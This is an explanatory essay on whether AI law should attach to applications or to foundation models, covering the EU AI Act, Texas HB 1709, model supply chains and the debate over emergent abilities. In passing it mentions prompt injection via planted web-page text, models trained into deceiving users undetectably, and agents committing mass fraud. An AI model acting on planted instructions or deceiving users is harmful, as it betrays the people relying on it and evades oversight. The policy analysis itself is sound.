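# Regulating AI applications or foundation models: do rules on uses miss capability jumps that cross sectors?

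## Models, applications and the points where law can attach

Governments that regulate artificial intelligence must decide what triggers a rule. Under application-based regulation, also called use-based regulation, duties begin when someone uses AI for a purpose that the rule lists or describes, such as ranking job candidates. Under model-based regulation, duties begin when a model has a certain property, such as training that used more than a set amount of computation. Under developer-based regulation, they begin when a company has a certain property, such as a research budget above a set sum. The European Union's AI Act contains both application-based and model-based rules.

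The choice between regulating applications and regulating models became contentious once a single model could do many unrelated jobs. Critics of application-based rules argue that a model can gain a new ability, and people in many sectors can start to rely on it or misuse it, before legislators have identified the uses to regulate. Defenders reply that harm depends on how and where people use a model, so rules should apply to the use. Understanding the dispute requires knowing roughly how these models are made and how many companies handle one before it reaches a user.

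### Models for one task and models for many

Before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the AI systems that regulators dealt with mostly did one job each. Credit scoring is the standard example. A lender has records of past borrowers' incomes and debts, and of whether they repaid. A developer adjusts a model until its predictions match those known outcomes, then checks it on records held back from the training. In a 2024 Brookings commentary, *Effective AI regulation requires understanding general-purpose AI*, researchers who audit such models pointed out that the inputs and the prediction target are fixed in advance, so the design itself shows what the model is for. A credit-scoring model can't give medical advice or rank local coffee shops.

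A foundation model is trained on broad data without one task in mind and can be adapted to many. EU law calls it a "general-purpose AI model" and requires, as part of the definition, that it be "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks". In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) regard the training method, self-supervision, as perhaps its most distinctive feature. The software hides a word in a passage, or cuts the passage short, then has the model predict what is missing and checks the prediction against the original text. Because nobody has to label the data, developers can train on a large part of the public internet. In learning to predict so much text, the model builds an internal representation of how words relate, which is also useful for tasks that no one trained it on.

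Developers of the most advanced models publish little about this process, but a team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence documented theirs in full in *K2-Horizon* (2026). Their largest model first learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) over 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and other material, then over about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen data. The team then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program scores the results, and training favours the successful attempts. They trained separate versions for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning and following instructions, merged them into one model, and fixed the remaining weaknesses with worked demonstrations. So a developer can train a model "without one task in mind" and still choose areas to strengthen.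 The areas this team chose are broad. Skill at search, for example, is as useful to a stalker as to a journalist.

Developers and users can still substantially change how a finished model behaves. Fine-tuning is further training on narrower data, such as a large set of radiological images. Prompting takes less effort because the user only writes an instruction. Developers can also connect the model to tools such as a web browser or a file system, and with the right surrounding software it becomes an agent that plans and carries out a series of steps. An AI system is a model together with the software, tools and interface that make it usable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than a hundred experts, gives the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and content processing.

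An application is narrower still. It is an AI system put to a particular use in a particular setting. One hiring decision can involve several applications. The Brookings commentary lists an employer who tells a general-purpose model to screen job applications, an interviewer who has it summarise notes, a candidate who uses it to draft a cover letter and a former boss who uses it to write the reference. All four uses affect who gets the job, but a rule about "ranking job candidates" would most naturally cover only the screening.

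### One model's path to its users

Composer 2, a programming model that the software company Cursor launched in March 2026, is a convenient case because its history is public. It began as Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI with about a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor chose Kimi after evaluating coding knowledge and related skills. Cursor trained it further on data consisting mostly of code, then ran reinforcement learning on programming tasks, giving it the same kinds of tools as in the finished product for editing files, running commands and searching the web. A third company, Fireworks AI, hosted the platform for this work, according to a statement from Moonshot that Willison (2026) reproduced.

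Moonshot is the developer in this chain. Cursor is both an adapter, because it changed the model, and an integrator, because it built the changed model into a product. A firm that buys the product for its staff is the deployer, and the programmer who works with it is the user. EU law groups these roles into providers, who develop and supply a model or system, and deployers, who use a system in their own work. Wang and colleagues note that under Article 25 of the AI Act, a deployer who substantially modifies a system or changes its purpose legally becomes a provider.

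People who use an AI product may not know which model it was built on. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* reports that Cursor's launch post did not name Kimi as the base model. The original developer also cannot be sure what its model will be able to do after others modify it. Cursor found that reinforcement learning raised both the model's average score and its chance of solving a problem at least once in several attempts, and took this as a sign that the training had widened the range of problems the model could solve. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) argues that companies that modify a model can make rules on the original developer ineffective, either by improving the model's capabilities or by weakening its safeguards.

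Suppose a bank's programmers use Composer 2 to write software for screening loan applications, and the software unlawfully rejects some applicants. A rule on lending uses would apply to the screening software and so to the bank, but it might well not cover the programming model that wrote the code. A model-based rule could have applied to Kimi K2.5 before Cursor downloaded it, and a developer-based rule could have applied to Moonshot or Cursor if either was large enough. The rejected applicants might also sue under discrimination law, which is technology-neutral, meaning that it governs the conduct or the harm regardless of the tool used.

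LawAI's *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer for American lawmakers, identifies seven places to intervene between the chip manufacturer and the end user. It also separates rules that aim to prevent harm from rules that respond to it. Liability does some of both, because the prospect of paying compensation gives companies a reason to take care beforehand. But a response after the event may reach only the person most directly involved in the harm. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the policy analyst Dean Ball gives the example of AI agents that commit 10,000 successful frauds in a day. The police would pursue each case, but the developer whose model made the frauds possible might face no consequences.

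Courts and regulators have already had to decide whether to act against an application or the model beneath it. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes the prosecution in China of the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot application, for producing obscene material. The court faulted the application's developers rather than the underlying model, because components they had added led it to produce the obscene text. In 2023, Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data used to train GPT-3.5, its underlying model at the time. OpenAI restored the service after adding disclosures. Sun and colleagues observe that the restriction applied to the service, while the data may have stayed embedded in the model.

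Fine-tuning makes it harder to divide responsibility between companies. American product liability law generally holds a component's supplier responsible only if the component itself was defective or the supplier had a substantial part in building it into the larger product. That rule works for a brake pad, which remains a separate part of the car. Wang and colleagues argue that a fine-tuned model has no such separate parts, so a court would have to work out what each company changed and which change led to the harm.

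### Triggers and duties

Every rule of this kind has a trigger, which is the fact that brings a person, product or activity under it, and duties, which are what somebody must then do. The trigger and the duties can apply at different points in the chain. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), who prefer developer-based triggers, describe a statute that would apply to any company that had trained at least one model above a compute threshold (a set amount of training computation). Its duties could then cover the company's conduct as a whole, including how it guards its technical secrets and watches for sabotage by its own staff, so many of them would have little to do with any particular model.

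European law already works partly in this way. The European Commission explains, in its questions and answers on the code of practice for general-purpose AI, that all providers of such models have transparency and copyright obligations, but only providers of the most advanced ones have safety and security obligations. Coverage therefore depends on the class of model, and covered companies then have continuing duties, such as reporting serious incidents. According to the law firm BCLP's summary, *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a provider has two days to report that its model led to serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

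Conversely, a law triggered by how AI is used can impose duties on developers. Texas bill HB 1709, which legislators considered until March 2025, would have covered AI that could materially affect a consumer's access to employment or to services such as banking or insurance. It would have placed duties on developers and distributors as well as on the businesses using the system.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of American state and international regimes for the most advanced AI, found that nearly all of them have companies assess dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks and secure their models against theft. The regimes differ over what they govern. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) considers triggers based on a developer's headcount, the cost of the computation behind a model, test results (for example, at finding software vulnerabilities)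 and the number of a model's commercial users. The last is unusual because it measures how widely people depend on a model without anyone having to describe what they do with it.

### Capability, propensity and risk

"Dangerous model" is a loose phrase, because risk depends on at least two properties of the model, its capabilities (what it can do) and its propensities (what it tends to do), as well as on the setting. The EU code treats capabilities and propensities as separate sources of risk. BCLP's summary gives offensive cyber ability as an example of a capability, and lawlessness and poor reliability as examples of propensities.

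A model has the capability to find security flaws in software, for example, if it can find them given time and suitable tools. Its propensity determines whether it will do so for an anonymous stranger, or unprompted during another task. The expected harm also depends on who runs the model, what it can connect to and how quickly the software's owners fix the flaws, so a security team and a criminal gang could produce opposite results with identical copies.

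A model's capability is less fixed than the definition suggests, because it depends partly on the tools and computing time available to the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan point to OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model that performs better on many tasks when it has more computing time to work through a question. A test without those tools or that extra time may understate what a model can do.

Both camps draw on these distinctions. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Regulating Multifunctionality*, compare a foundation model to a Swiss army knife, and note that even a kitchen knife can dice a tomato, open a parcel or fend off an intruder. LawAI compares it to an electric motor, whose safety depends on what someone builds around it. Wang and colleagues conclude that because risk varies with use, regulators should generally target applications and their consequences, and turn to technical properties of models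 only as a last resort. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that rules at the point of use are poorly suited to some risks. If training has left a model with a tendency to deceive, its users usually cannot detect this and may themselves be deceived.

### The gap argument

One argument against relying on application rules alone is that, as Coglianese and Crum see it, specifying every use of a foundation model in advance is impossible. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that legislators writing such rules would have to identify the main risks of each use at the outset, including uses in kinds of business or science that do not exist yet. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably and evidence about their effects takes time to gather, so policymakers risk acting too early on weak evidence or too late on good evidence.

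These claims do not yet add up to a gap in the law. If legislators could see new abilities coming, they could describe the uses beforehand. If the abilities spread slowly, they could describe them afterwards. And a use that appears on no AI list may still fall under fraud or negligence law, or under a sector regulator, an authority responsible for one field such as banking or medicines. The argument therefore needs a premise about each of these escape routes. Its conclusion is limited: it asks for some duties further upstream, which is compatible with keeping every application rule in force, and it leaves open whether the trigger should be the model or the developer. In full it runs:

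1. Application-based rules reach only uses that someone has described.
2. Models gain important abilities that nobody planned or foresaw.
3. Those abilities reach many sectors before anyone has described the uses they make possible.
4. Existing law and sector regulators cannot make up the difference in time.

Therefore, some duties should attach further upstream, to the model or to the company that develops it.

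## How application-based rules decide what they cover, and the case for them

The argument that application-based rules leave gaps starts from the claim that they cover only uses someone has described. How far that holds depends on who describes the uses and how loosely. Under the EU's AI Act, legislators listed uses, and each provider states what its system is for. American bills like the one Texas considered in 2025 describe an effect on a person's life, such as losing access to insurance, without specifying the use.

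### The EU test for high-risk systems

The AI Act bans a few practices and places heavier duties on systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, lists nine banned practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. In 2026, legislators added the ninth, which covers AI that generates non-consensual sexual images.

A provider has to work out whether its system is high-risk before putting it on the market. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

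The provider starts with the system's intended purpose. Article 3(12) defines this as the use the provider intends, including its context and conditions, as the provider describes it in instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. Any other use falls outside that purpose, even if the provider could have foreseen it.

Article 6 then offers two routes into the high-risk class. One is for products. It applies when the system is a product, or a safety component of one, under the EU product laws listed in Annex I, and those laws require an outside body to assess it. The other route is Annex III, which names eight areas:

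- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education and vocational training
- employment
- essential private and public services
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- justice and democratic processes

Only specific uses within each area count, and the distinctions are narrow. For example, the list includes scoring a person's creditworthiness but not a company's. The European Commission interprets the list as leaving out company scoring even when the system also assesses an owner who is personally backing the company's loan.

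A provider whose system is on the list can claim an exemption under Article 6(3). It must show that the system does a narrow procedural task, prepares for a human assessment, improves work a person has already finished, or looks for patterns in past decisions. Systems that profile people cannot be exempted. The provider must also document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database, as Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) explains.

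Adding a human reviewer does not by itself take a system out of the class, because its purpose stays the same. Splitting the system into harmless-looking parts does not either, because the Commission would treat linked components, including AI agents that coordinate their actions, as one system if together they serve a listed purpose.

General-purpose assistants are hard to fit into this scheme because a provider may say only that its assistant helps with many tasks. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reasons that users decide what such a tool is for and may therefore take on a provider's obligations under Article 25. Under the Commission's draft, though, if a provider presents a system as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, those uses count as part of the system's intended purpose, which makes it high-risk. A disclaimer in the terms of service does not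 change this if the advertising promotes the excluded use.

The Commission would apply this reading particularly to uses that are feasible and foreseeable given what the system can do. Coverage could therefore widen as a model improves, even if the provider's marketing stayed the same. But an assistant that becomes very good at something outside Annex III and the product laws does not become high-risk.

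The Commission must review the list every year and can add uses through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block. Under Article 7(1), a new use must fall within one of the eight existing areas and pose at least as much risk as the uses already listed. Adding a ninth area would require amending the Act itself.

None of the high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses and on 2 August 2027 for the product route, but the Digital Omnibus, a 2026 law that amended the Act, moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Legislators adopted the original list in June 2024, so it will be about three and a half years old when the first duties apply.

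### "Consequential decisions" in Texas

HB 1709, the *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, would have covered any AI system that was a "substantial factor" in a "consequential decision". A decision was consequential if it had a material, legal or similarly significant effect on a consumer's access to any of thirteen things, or on their cost or terms, including employment, housing, insurance, health care and parole. The bill did not define "decision". This part of the test did not depend on the provider's stated purpose, so the bill could have covered a way of pricing insurance that nobody had thought of in 2025 from its first day of use.

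Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that this breadth would have made the bill very burdensome. One hiring decision contains many smaller ones, and they read the bill as covering those too. In their example, a small business advertises a job on social media. The platform's algorithm "decides" who sees the advert, so the business might have to write an impact assessment and a risk management plan for its use of social media. They think an employer who asks a language model to help draft the job description could face the same requirements.

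The bill's text is narrower than that example suggests. It exempted small businesses, so the employer in the example would have had no duties under it. A factor counted as "substantial" only if someone considered it, it was likely to alter the outcome, and it weighed more heavily than any other factor. Help with a job description would rarely meet all three conditions. The advertising algorithm is a harder case, because if the relevant decision is who sees the advert, the algorithm makes it almost alone. A large employer using one might well have had to write the assessment.

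Other parts of the drafting were confusing. The bill defined a "consumer" as someone acting in an individual or household context, and excluded anyone acting in an employment context. Read literally, that could leave out job applicants, even though employment was one of the thirteen categories. The bill also excluded a long list of technologies, including spreadsheets, cybersecurity tools and simple chat tools. Each exclusion lapsed if the technology was a substantial factor in a consequential decision. But that was already the test for coverage, so the list seems to have excluded nothing.

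Deployers would have had to assess each covered system every year, and again within ninety days of a substantial modification. The assessments were mainly about unlawful discrimination, so even where the trigger covered a new use, deployers would have had to look mainly for that one kind of harm.

One of the bill's separate prohibitions would have banned systems "capable of producing" certain unlawful sexual images, regardless of their intended use. Read literally, that might cover many ordinary image generators.

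HB 1709 never became law. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Consumer protection measures in Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (HB 1709)*, a new bill, HB 149, replaced it in March 2025. Texas enacted HB 149 on 22 June, according to AGORA's *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act (2025 Update) (HB 149)* (2025). HB 1709's framework still matters because legislators in at least a dozen states have proposed the same basic one, by Ball and Ramakrishnan's count.

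### One assistant, four uses

Suppose a company with 2,000 employees and offices in Munich and Dallas subscribes to a general-purpose assistant. Its staff use it in four ways. Taking each use separately, and supposing that HB 1709 had passed, the two tests give these results:

| Use | EU AI Act | Texas HB 1709 |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking CVs | High-risk | Probably covered, if the ranking outweighs every other factor |
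| Drafting a job advert | Doubtful, probably outside | Doubtful, probably outside |
| Emotional support | No category for ordinary text chat | No category, unless it harmfully manipulates the user |
| Searching software for security flaws | No category | No category |

CV ranking is easy to classify in Munich. Examples in the European Commission's *Employment* guidance class a tool that scores and shortlists candidates as high-risk, even when recruiters can override it. If the assistant's provider had left recruitment open as a use, the duties would fall on the provider. If the provider had clearly excluded it, the company could become the legal provider by changing the assistant's purpose. In Dallas, unlike in Munich, coverage would have depended on how recruiters used the ranking. The Texas bill might not have covered a ranking that they treated as one consideration among several.

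The job advert falls between two of the Commission's examples. A system that targets adverts at particular social media users is high-risk, because it affects who learns about the job. A system that only checks an advert for discriminatory wording is not high-risk. Drafting the text looks closer to checking it, although a badly worded advert can put people off applying. If the assistant also chose the audience and placed the advert, the Commission would probably treat the whole sequence as one high-risk system.

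Suppose an employee starts talking to the assistant every night about a divorce. Annex III has no entry for counselling or companionship. Its entry on emotion recognition falls under biometrics, so it covers systems that infer feelings from data such as a face or voice. An employer who used such a system on staff would generally violate the ban on emotion recognition at work. Selling the assistant as a treatment for depression might bring it under medical-device law, and so into the product route. An ordinary text conversation would trigger neither rule. HB 1709 covered decisions about access to health care, but a supportive conversation does not usually determine access. The bill's ban on manipulative techniques would have applied only where the manipulation caused, or was likely to cause, significant harm.

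Searching software for flaws is even further from meeting either test. The EU's infrastructure category covers safety components in digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the draft guidelines distinguish safety functions from optimisation and quality control, and recital 55 of the Act excludes components meant solely for cybersecurity. An assistant that inspects software from outside isn't a component of it anyway. Under the Texas test, finding a flaw doesn't decide anyone's access to anything. Yet the same flaw might be present in hospitals, banks and power companies, so a skill that neither test covers could affect several areas that both lists were written to protect. Computer-misuse law would still apply to a criminal who exploited the flaw, and the EU has separate duties for providers of the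 most capable models.

The Commission's approach to general-purpose systems complicates the table. If the provider never excluded recruitment, the assistant would be high-risk as a whole, and its risk controls might incidentally help the employee who uses it for emotional support. A provider could avoid the high-risk classification by consistently excluding every listed use. The assistant could then still give emotional support and search for flaws without triggering any high-risk duties.

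So the first premise is about right for the EU list but too strong for HB 1709, which could have covered uses that nobody had described. HB 1709 mostly could not have covered harm that doesn't take the form of a decision about a particular person. A new ability matters most to the gap argument when it causes such harm.

### Why defenders prefer rules on uses

Defenders of application-based rules do not need the lists to be complete. They need rules on models to be worse.

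Wang and colleagues argue that lawmakers could write general rules on discrimination and explanation for older AI systems because tools for hiring, credit scoring and tenant screening all helped someone make a decision about a person. A general-purpose model has no such common function. People worry about unsuitable material and creative rights when it writes a children's story, and about invented facts and client confidentiality when it drafts a legal document. Wang and colleagues argue that these uses share no regulatory objective, so a rule on the model has to leave out the details that make each use risky. Such a rule can cover only technical properties such as size and training computation, which makes it "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

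This is persuasive for harms that arise separately in each use, but less so when many users depend on the same vulnerable system. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text on a web page to trick an AI agent that reads it. They argue that one attack on a widely used system could cause failures across the economy, even if the model could not cause catastrophic harm by itself. A bank and a hospital would suffer different losses, but both would need the same repair and neither could make it alone, which looks like a shared regulatory objective.

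In *AI Is Not A Product*, Leicht objects that rules for particular products or harms leave no place to make trade-offs across sectors. The knowledge and teaching ability that make a model a good tutor may also make it useful to a criminal. Fraud specialists will see the scams, trade unions will see the lost jobs, and each group will ask for restrictions without having to weigh the benefits in other sectors. I think the problem is real, but the tutoring example also partly supports application-based rules.

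A rule on uses can punish fraud without restricting tutoring, whereas a restriction on the underlying ability would affect both. But enforcing the rule depends on someone catching the fraudster.

Leicht's point about cumulative effects is harder to answer. If smartphones and social media did damage teenagers' mental health, no single product launch caused it, and a regulator judging each launch separately would have had little reason to object. Emotional support from AI could cause harm in the same way, with each conversation looking harmless while the habit spreads. A rule applied to the model at release might miss this too, because the effect depends on how many people rely on such systems and for what.

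### Whether safety belongs to the model

Wang and colleagues also doubt that anyone can test a foundation model in a way that supports regulation. A credit-scoring model has a fixed task, so different evaluators can repeat the same test. Testers of a foundation model have to choose which general abilities to measure, such as reasoning, and often use multiple-choice questions that look little like real work. Fine-tuning and prompting then change how the model behaves.

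Testing the model alone therefore means judging a technical system without the people, institutions and tasks around it, a mistake that Selbst, one of the paper's authors, had earlier called the "framing trap". Wang and colleagues apply this to SB 1047, a vetoed California bill that would have required developers to assess, before release, whether a model could cause or materially enable critical harm. They argue that such an assessment can misidentify where the harm comes from.

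Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the broader claim in the title of their 2024 essay, *AI safety is not a model property*. One of their examples is a persuasive email. The model that writes it has no way to distinguish a marketer from a fraudster, because they differ in how they use the email.

The computer scientist Andrew Ng uses fake product reviews to make a similar point in *Why the DEFIANCE Act and FTC Ban on Fake Product Reviews*. A model cannot easily tell whether a request for help with a review comes from a real customer or a spammer, and a company that publishes its model's weights can't control what others do with them. Ng thinks the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, was right not to pursue model makers over fake reviews. He would stop the harmful application instead. A February 2026 article in IEEE Spectrum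 makes the same recommendation in its title, "Don't Regulate AI Models. Regulate AI Use".

A commentary in Fortune (2026) adds that nobody can certify how a system will behave with a tool that does not exist yet, and recommends continuous evaluation in real conditions. This is a good objection to relying on a single test before release. It also applies to the EU's high-risk classification, which providers make before sale based on the uses they can foresee.

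Ball and Ramakrishnan accept much of this. They agree that safety is often a property of the systems and processes around a model, and write that there is "no such thing as a safe model per se". But they expect frontier companies to control most of those systems and processes, so they think the argument supports rules on developers. Their point that users usually cannot detect a deceptive model also counts against HB 1709, which required deployers to provide risk information only as far as they reasonably knew it or could obtain it.

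The email and review examples also suit Ng's side better than some others would. Writing a review is usually harmless, and a fake one does limited damage before somebody removes it. Someone with bad intentions would still have to use a model that can find serious flaws in widely used software, but the damage could be much larger and might come before any regulator can act. The case for waiting until the context is known gets weaker as the possible harm gets larger and faster.

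### Avoidance and burden

Wang and colleagues warn that companies can design around technical triggers. They cite EU law on genetically modified crops, which targeted plants altered with recombinant DNA technology. Seed producers turned to mutagenesis, which uses chemicals or radiation to cause random genetic changes. Mutagenesis also produced crops with commercially desirable traits, and its risks may have been as great or greater. A rule tied to training computation could similarly encourage developers to reach the same abilities with less computation. It might also cover something harmless, such as a climate model that needs a lot of computation.

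The analogy is a strong argument against rules that depend on how developers build a model, but a weaker one against rules triggered by what the model can do or by the size of the company. Providers can also avoid application rules by changing a product description or dividing a system into parts, which is presumably why the Commission's draft addresses both.

Another argument for regulating uses is that it is feasible. Koonin writes in a Hoover Institution paper that rules on how people apply AI are potentially workable within a jurisdiction. He doubts that any one jurisdiction can limit which capabilities exist, since developers work in dozens of countries, researchers publish their knowledge and computing power is for sale. Texas, for example, can regulate how an employer in Dallas uses AI, whichever country the model came from. If Koonin is right, though, new capabilities will keep arriving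 from places Texas does not control, and Texas will have to deal with them through its rules on uses.

Ball and Ramakrishnan think rules on uses can be more burdensome than rules on models, though people tend to assume the opposite. A rule on models affects a small number of developers, while a rule on uses affects everyone who deploys them. Under HB 1709, ordinary businesses would have had to answer technical questions that expert researchers might find difficult. Some would have given up on AI, and others would have moved decisions about it to senior management. Ball and Ramakrishnan draw on the researcher Jeffrey Ding, who argues that general-purpose technologies bring most of their economic benefit when many people experiment with them. In the Hyperdimensional essay *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation*, Ball also complains that use-based rules may sound friendlier to markets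 but often cover far more.

HB 1709's small-business exemption and its strict definition of "substantial factor" would have reduced that burden, and the EU has exemptions for narrow tasks. But a rule's breadth is hard to separate from its burden. The wording that let HB 1709 reach unforeseen uses is also what Ball and Ramakrishnan complain about, and a shorter, more exact list would be less of a burden but would miss more uses.

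### When defenders accept upstream rules

Wang and colleagues also recommend tracing the whole chain of steps that leads to a harm, including those outside the AI system, and strengthening the barriers along it. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill as well as an idea, so governments can screen suppliers and license researchers. AI might weaken these barriers by merging several steps, suggesting materials that are easier to obtain, or saving time, but Wang and colleagues think the physical barriers would probably remain. Software attacks face fewer physical barriers, because someone who has found a flaw may need no restricted material or laboratory to exploit it.

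They do allow rules triggered by technical properties, on three conditions. Technology-neutral regulation must be demonstrably impractical for the risk in question. The risk must be severe, plausible and attributable to the technology. The rule's benefits must also outweigh its harms. Nuclear safety is one of their examples, since waiting for contamination before acting would be absurd. Another is a requirement that image generators block sexual images of real people, because users can make such images instantly and victims struggle to get them removed.

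These conditions leave room for upstream rules. Wang and colleagues go further, writing that concern about dangerous, hard-to-anticipate applications "necessitates tech-specific regulation" to prevent disasters. That is close to the gap argument's conclusion. The remaining disagreement is about how many risks qualify and on what evidence.

Their position is least settled on the question of evidence. They want proof that ordinary regulation is impractical and that the risk is "plausible and evidence-based", but they acknowledge that there is often little or no historical data on catastrophic harms. Regulators can gather evidence as they go if abilities improve gradually, but may have to decide before they have it if an important ability appears suddenly.

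## What counts as a capability jump

The gap argument's second premise is that models gain important abilities that nobody planned or foresaw. Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether abilities appear suddenly, partly because they mean different things by "emergent". *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) collects several definitions, including an ability that nobody explicitly trained the model to have and one that appears abruptly and unpredictably. Policymakers often mean instead that a model has become good enough at a task to change what people do with it.

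### Three meanings of "jump"

A capability jump can be a departure from trend. To test for one, an analyst fits a trend to earlier models' results, uses it to forecast later models' results, and checks whether the actual results fall outside the forecast's margin of error. For example, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), a report from the research group Epoch AI, found that scores on a set of maths benchmarks rose faster once developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Developers had deliberately targeted this improvement in mathematics. A faster rise in an index of scores does not, however, show that models can now do any particular task.

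A jump can also be the crossing of a practical threshold. To test for one, evaluators name a task, the working conditions and the success rate at which people would start to act differently, then measure whether a model has reached that rate. Suppose a software company will delegate hour-long programming tasks once an AI agent completes 80% of them. In early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 80% only on tasks that take a person about 15 minutes. The nonprofit evaluator METR had found that the length of task agents could complete was doubling about every seven months. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, calculated that after two doublings, or 14 months, agents would complete tasks of about an hour at the 80% rate. The company would then change its practice all at once, even though the date was predictable from the trend and developers had been working on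 the skill all along.

Finally, a jump can be an ability that nobody trained for. Testing for this means comparing the model's abilities against the tasks and data its developer deliberately included in training. Outsiders can rarely do this because the leading companies publish little about training. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, learned some arithmetic from predicting text. The skill had little practical importance because calculators were already better at it, and by some measures it improved gradually as the models got larger.

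### The dispute over emergent abilities

GPT-3's arithmetic became a main piece of evidence in the dispute. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. They plotted the scores of model families of several sizes against training computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). On one set of arithmetic problems, GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of computation, then improved sharply at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Google's LaMDA models did the same at about 10²³ FLOP, roughly five times as much.

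Experts can misjudge what is holding a model back. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested the architecture or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance after about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training, without the major changes they had proposed.

Wei and colleagues acknowledged that many of their tests gave no credit for partly correct answers, which could hide gradual progress. For six tasks, they checked the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the right text, and found that it improved even among small models whose scores stayed near chance. But they could not predict from the loss when the scores would start to rise.

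*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) developed that doubt into a general explanation. Suppose a model's chance of getting each token right improves smoothly with size. If a test requires five correct tokens in a row, the score is roughly that chance raised to the fifth power, so it stays near zero for a long while and then climbs steeply.

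"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" rescored GPT-3 models' answers to arithmetic problems by how many tokens were wrong, and the sudden improvement became gradual. With more test questions, even the small models beat chance under the original all-or-nothing scoring. The paper also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tests, appeared under just two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice. By choosing a harsh enough measure, the researchers could even produce apparent jumps in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of any.

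In their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) argue that this critique went too far. Counting wrong tokens is a strange way to mark arithmetic, because writing 2724 instead of 9724 counts as only one error out of four, yet the answer is off by 7,000. Schaeffer and colleagues also set a high bar for calling a result emergent, requiring a score of 100 on a formula that compares the total gain with the typical gain between neighbouring models. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get only 8.5.

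Later experiments found some sharp changes even with continuous measures. Berti and colleagues describe work by Du and colleagues (2024), who trained models of three sizes and still saw jumps on two broad knowledge tests with such measures. Gu and colleagues (2025) found abrupt transitions in how models memorise facts, even when they measured the loss itself. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous breaks in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary.

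Other results favour gradual change. Sun and Wang (2025) analysed sets of 1,186 and 4,569 public models and found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks. Zhao and colleagues (2026) offer a way to reconcile sudden and gradual change. They trained 200 to 250 small models at each size on counting and addition, varying the random starting point. Near the critical size, some runs learned the task and others failed, with few in between, but the share of successful runs rose smoothly with size. If large models behave the same way, a developer could know the odds of success without knowing whether a particular training run will produce the ability.

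All-or-nothing scoring therefore probably explains many of the early examples, though not every sharp change. The best evidence for real discontinuities comes from models much smaller than today's leading ones.

### How steady progress can have sudden effects

Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation makes the sudden rise less mysterious, but the rise still appears in all-or-nothing results, which are often what people care about. An intruder who needs to complete 32 steps to break into a network may gain nothing from completing 29.

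If each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, a task of *k* steps succeeds with probability *p*ᵏ. For 32 steps:

| Success rate per step | Average steps correct, out of 32 | Chance of completing all 32 | Task length at which success falls to about 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 28.8 | 3.4% | 7 steps |
| 95% | 30.4 | 19.4% | 14 steps |
| 99% | 31.7 | 72.5% | 69 steps |

Between the top and bottom rows, the average number of correct steps rises by a tenth, while the chance of finishing rises about twentyfold. The last column uses a formula from *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025). If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, it achieves success rate *s* on tasks of about ln(*s*)/ln(*p*) steps. As *p* approaches 1, small gains per step therefore greatly lengthen the tasks it can complete.

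Someone who knew the success rate per step, and how fast it was improving, could use this arithmetic to predict when the whole task would become feasible. Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, drew an optimistic lesson from the metric critique and headed part of its article "Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Foreseeable". But the prediction only works if somebody has already chosen the task, broken it into steps and tested them. Legislators who hadn't thought of a use would have no reason to ask for that test.

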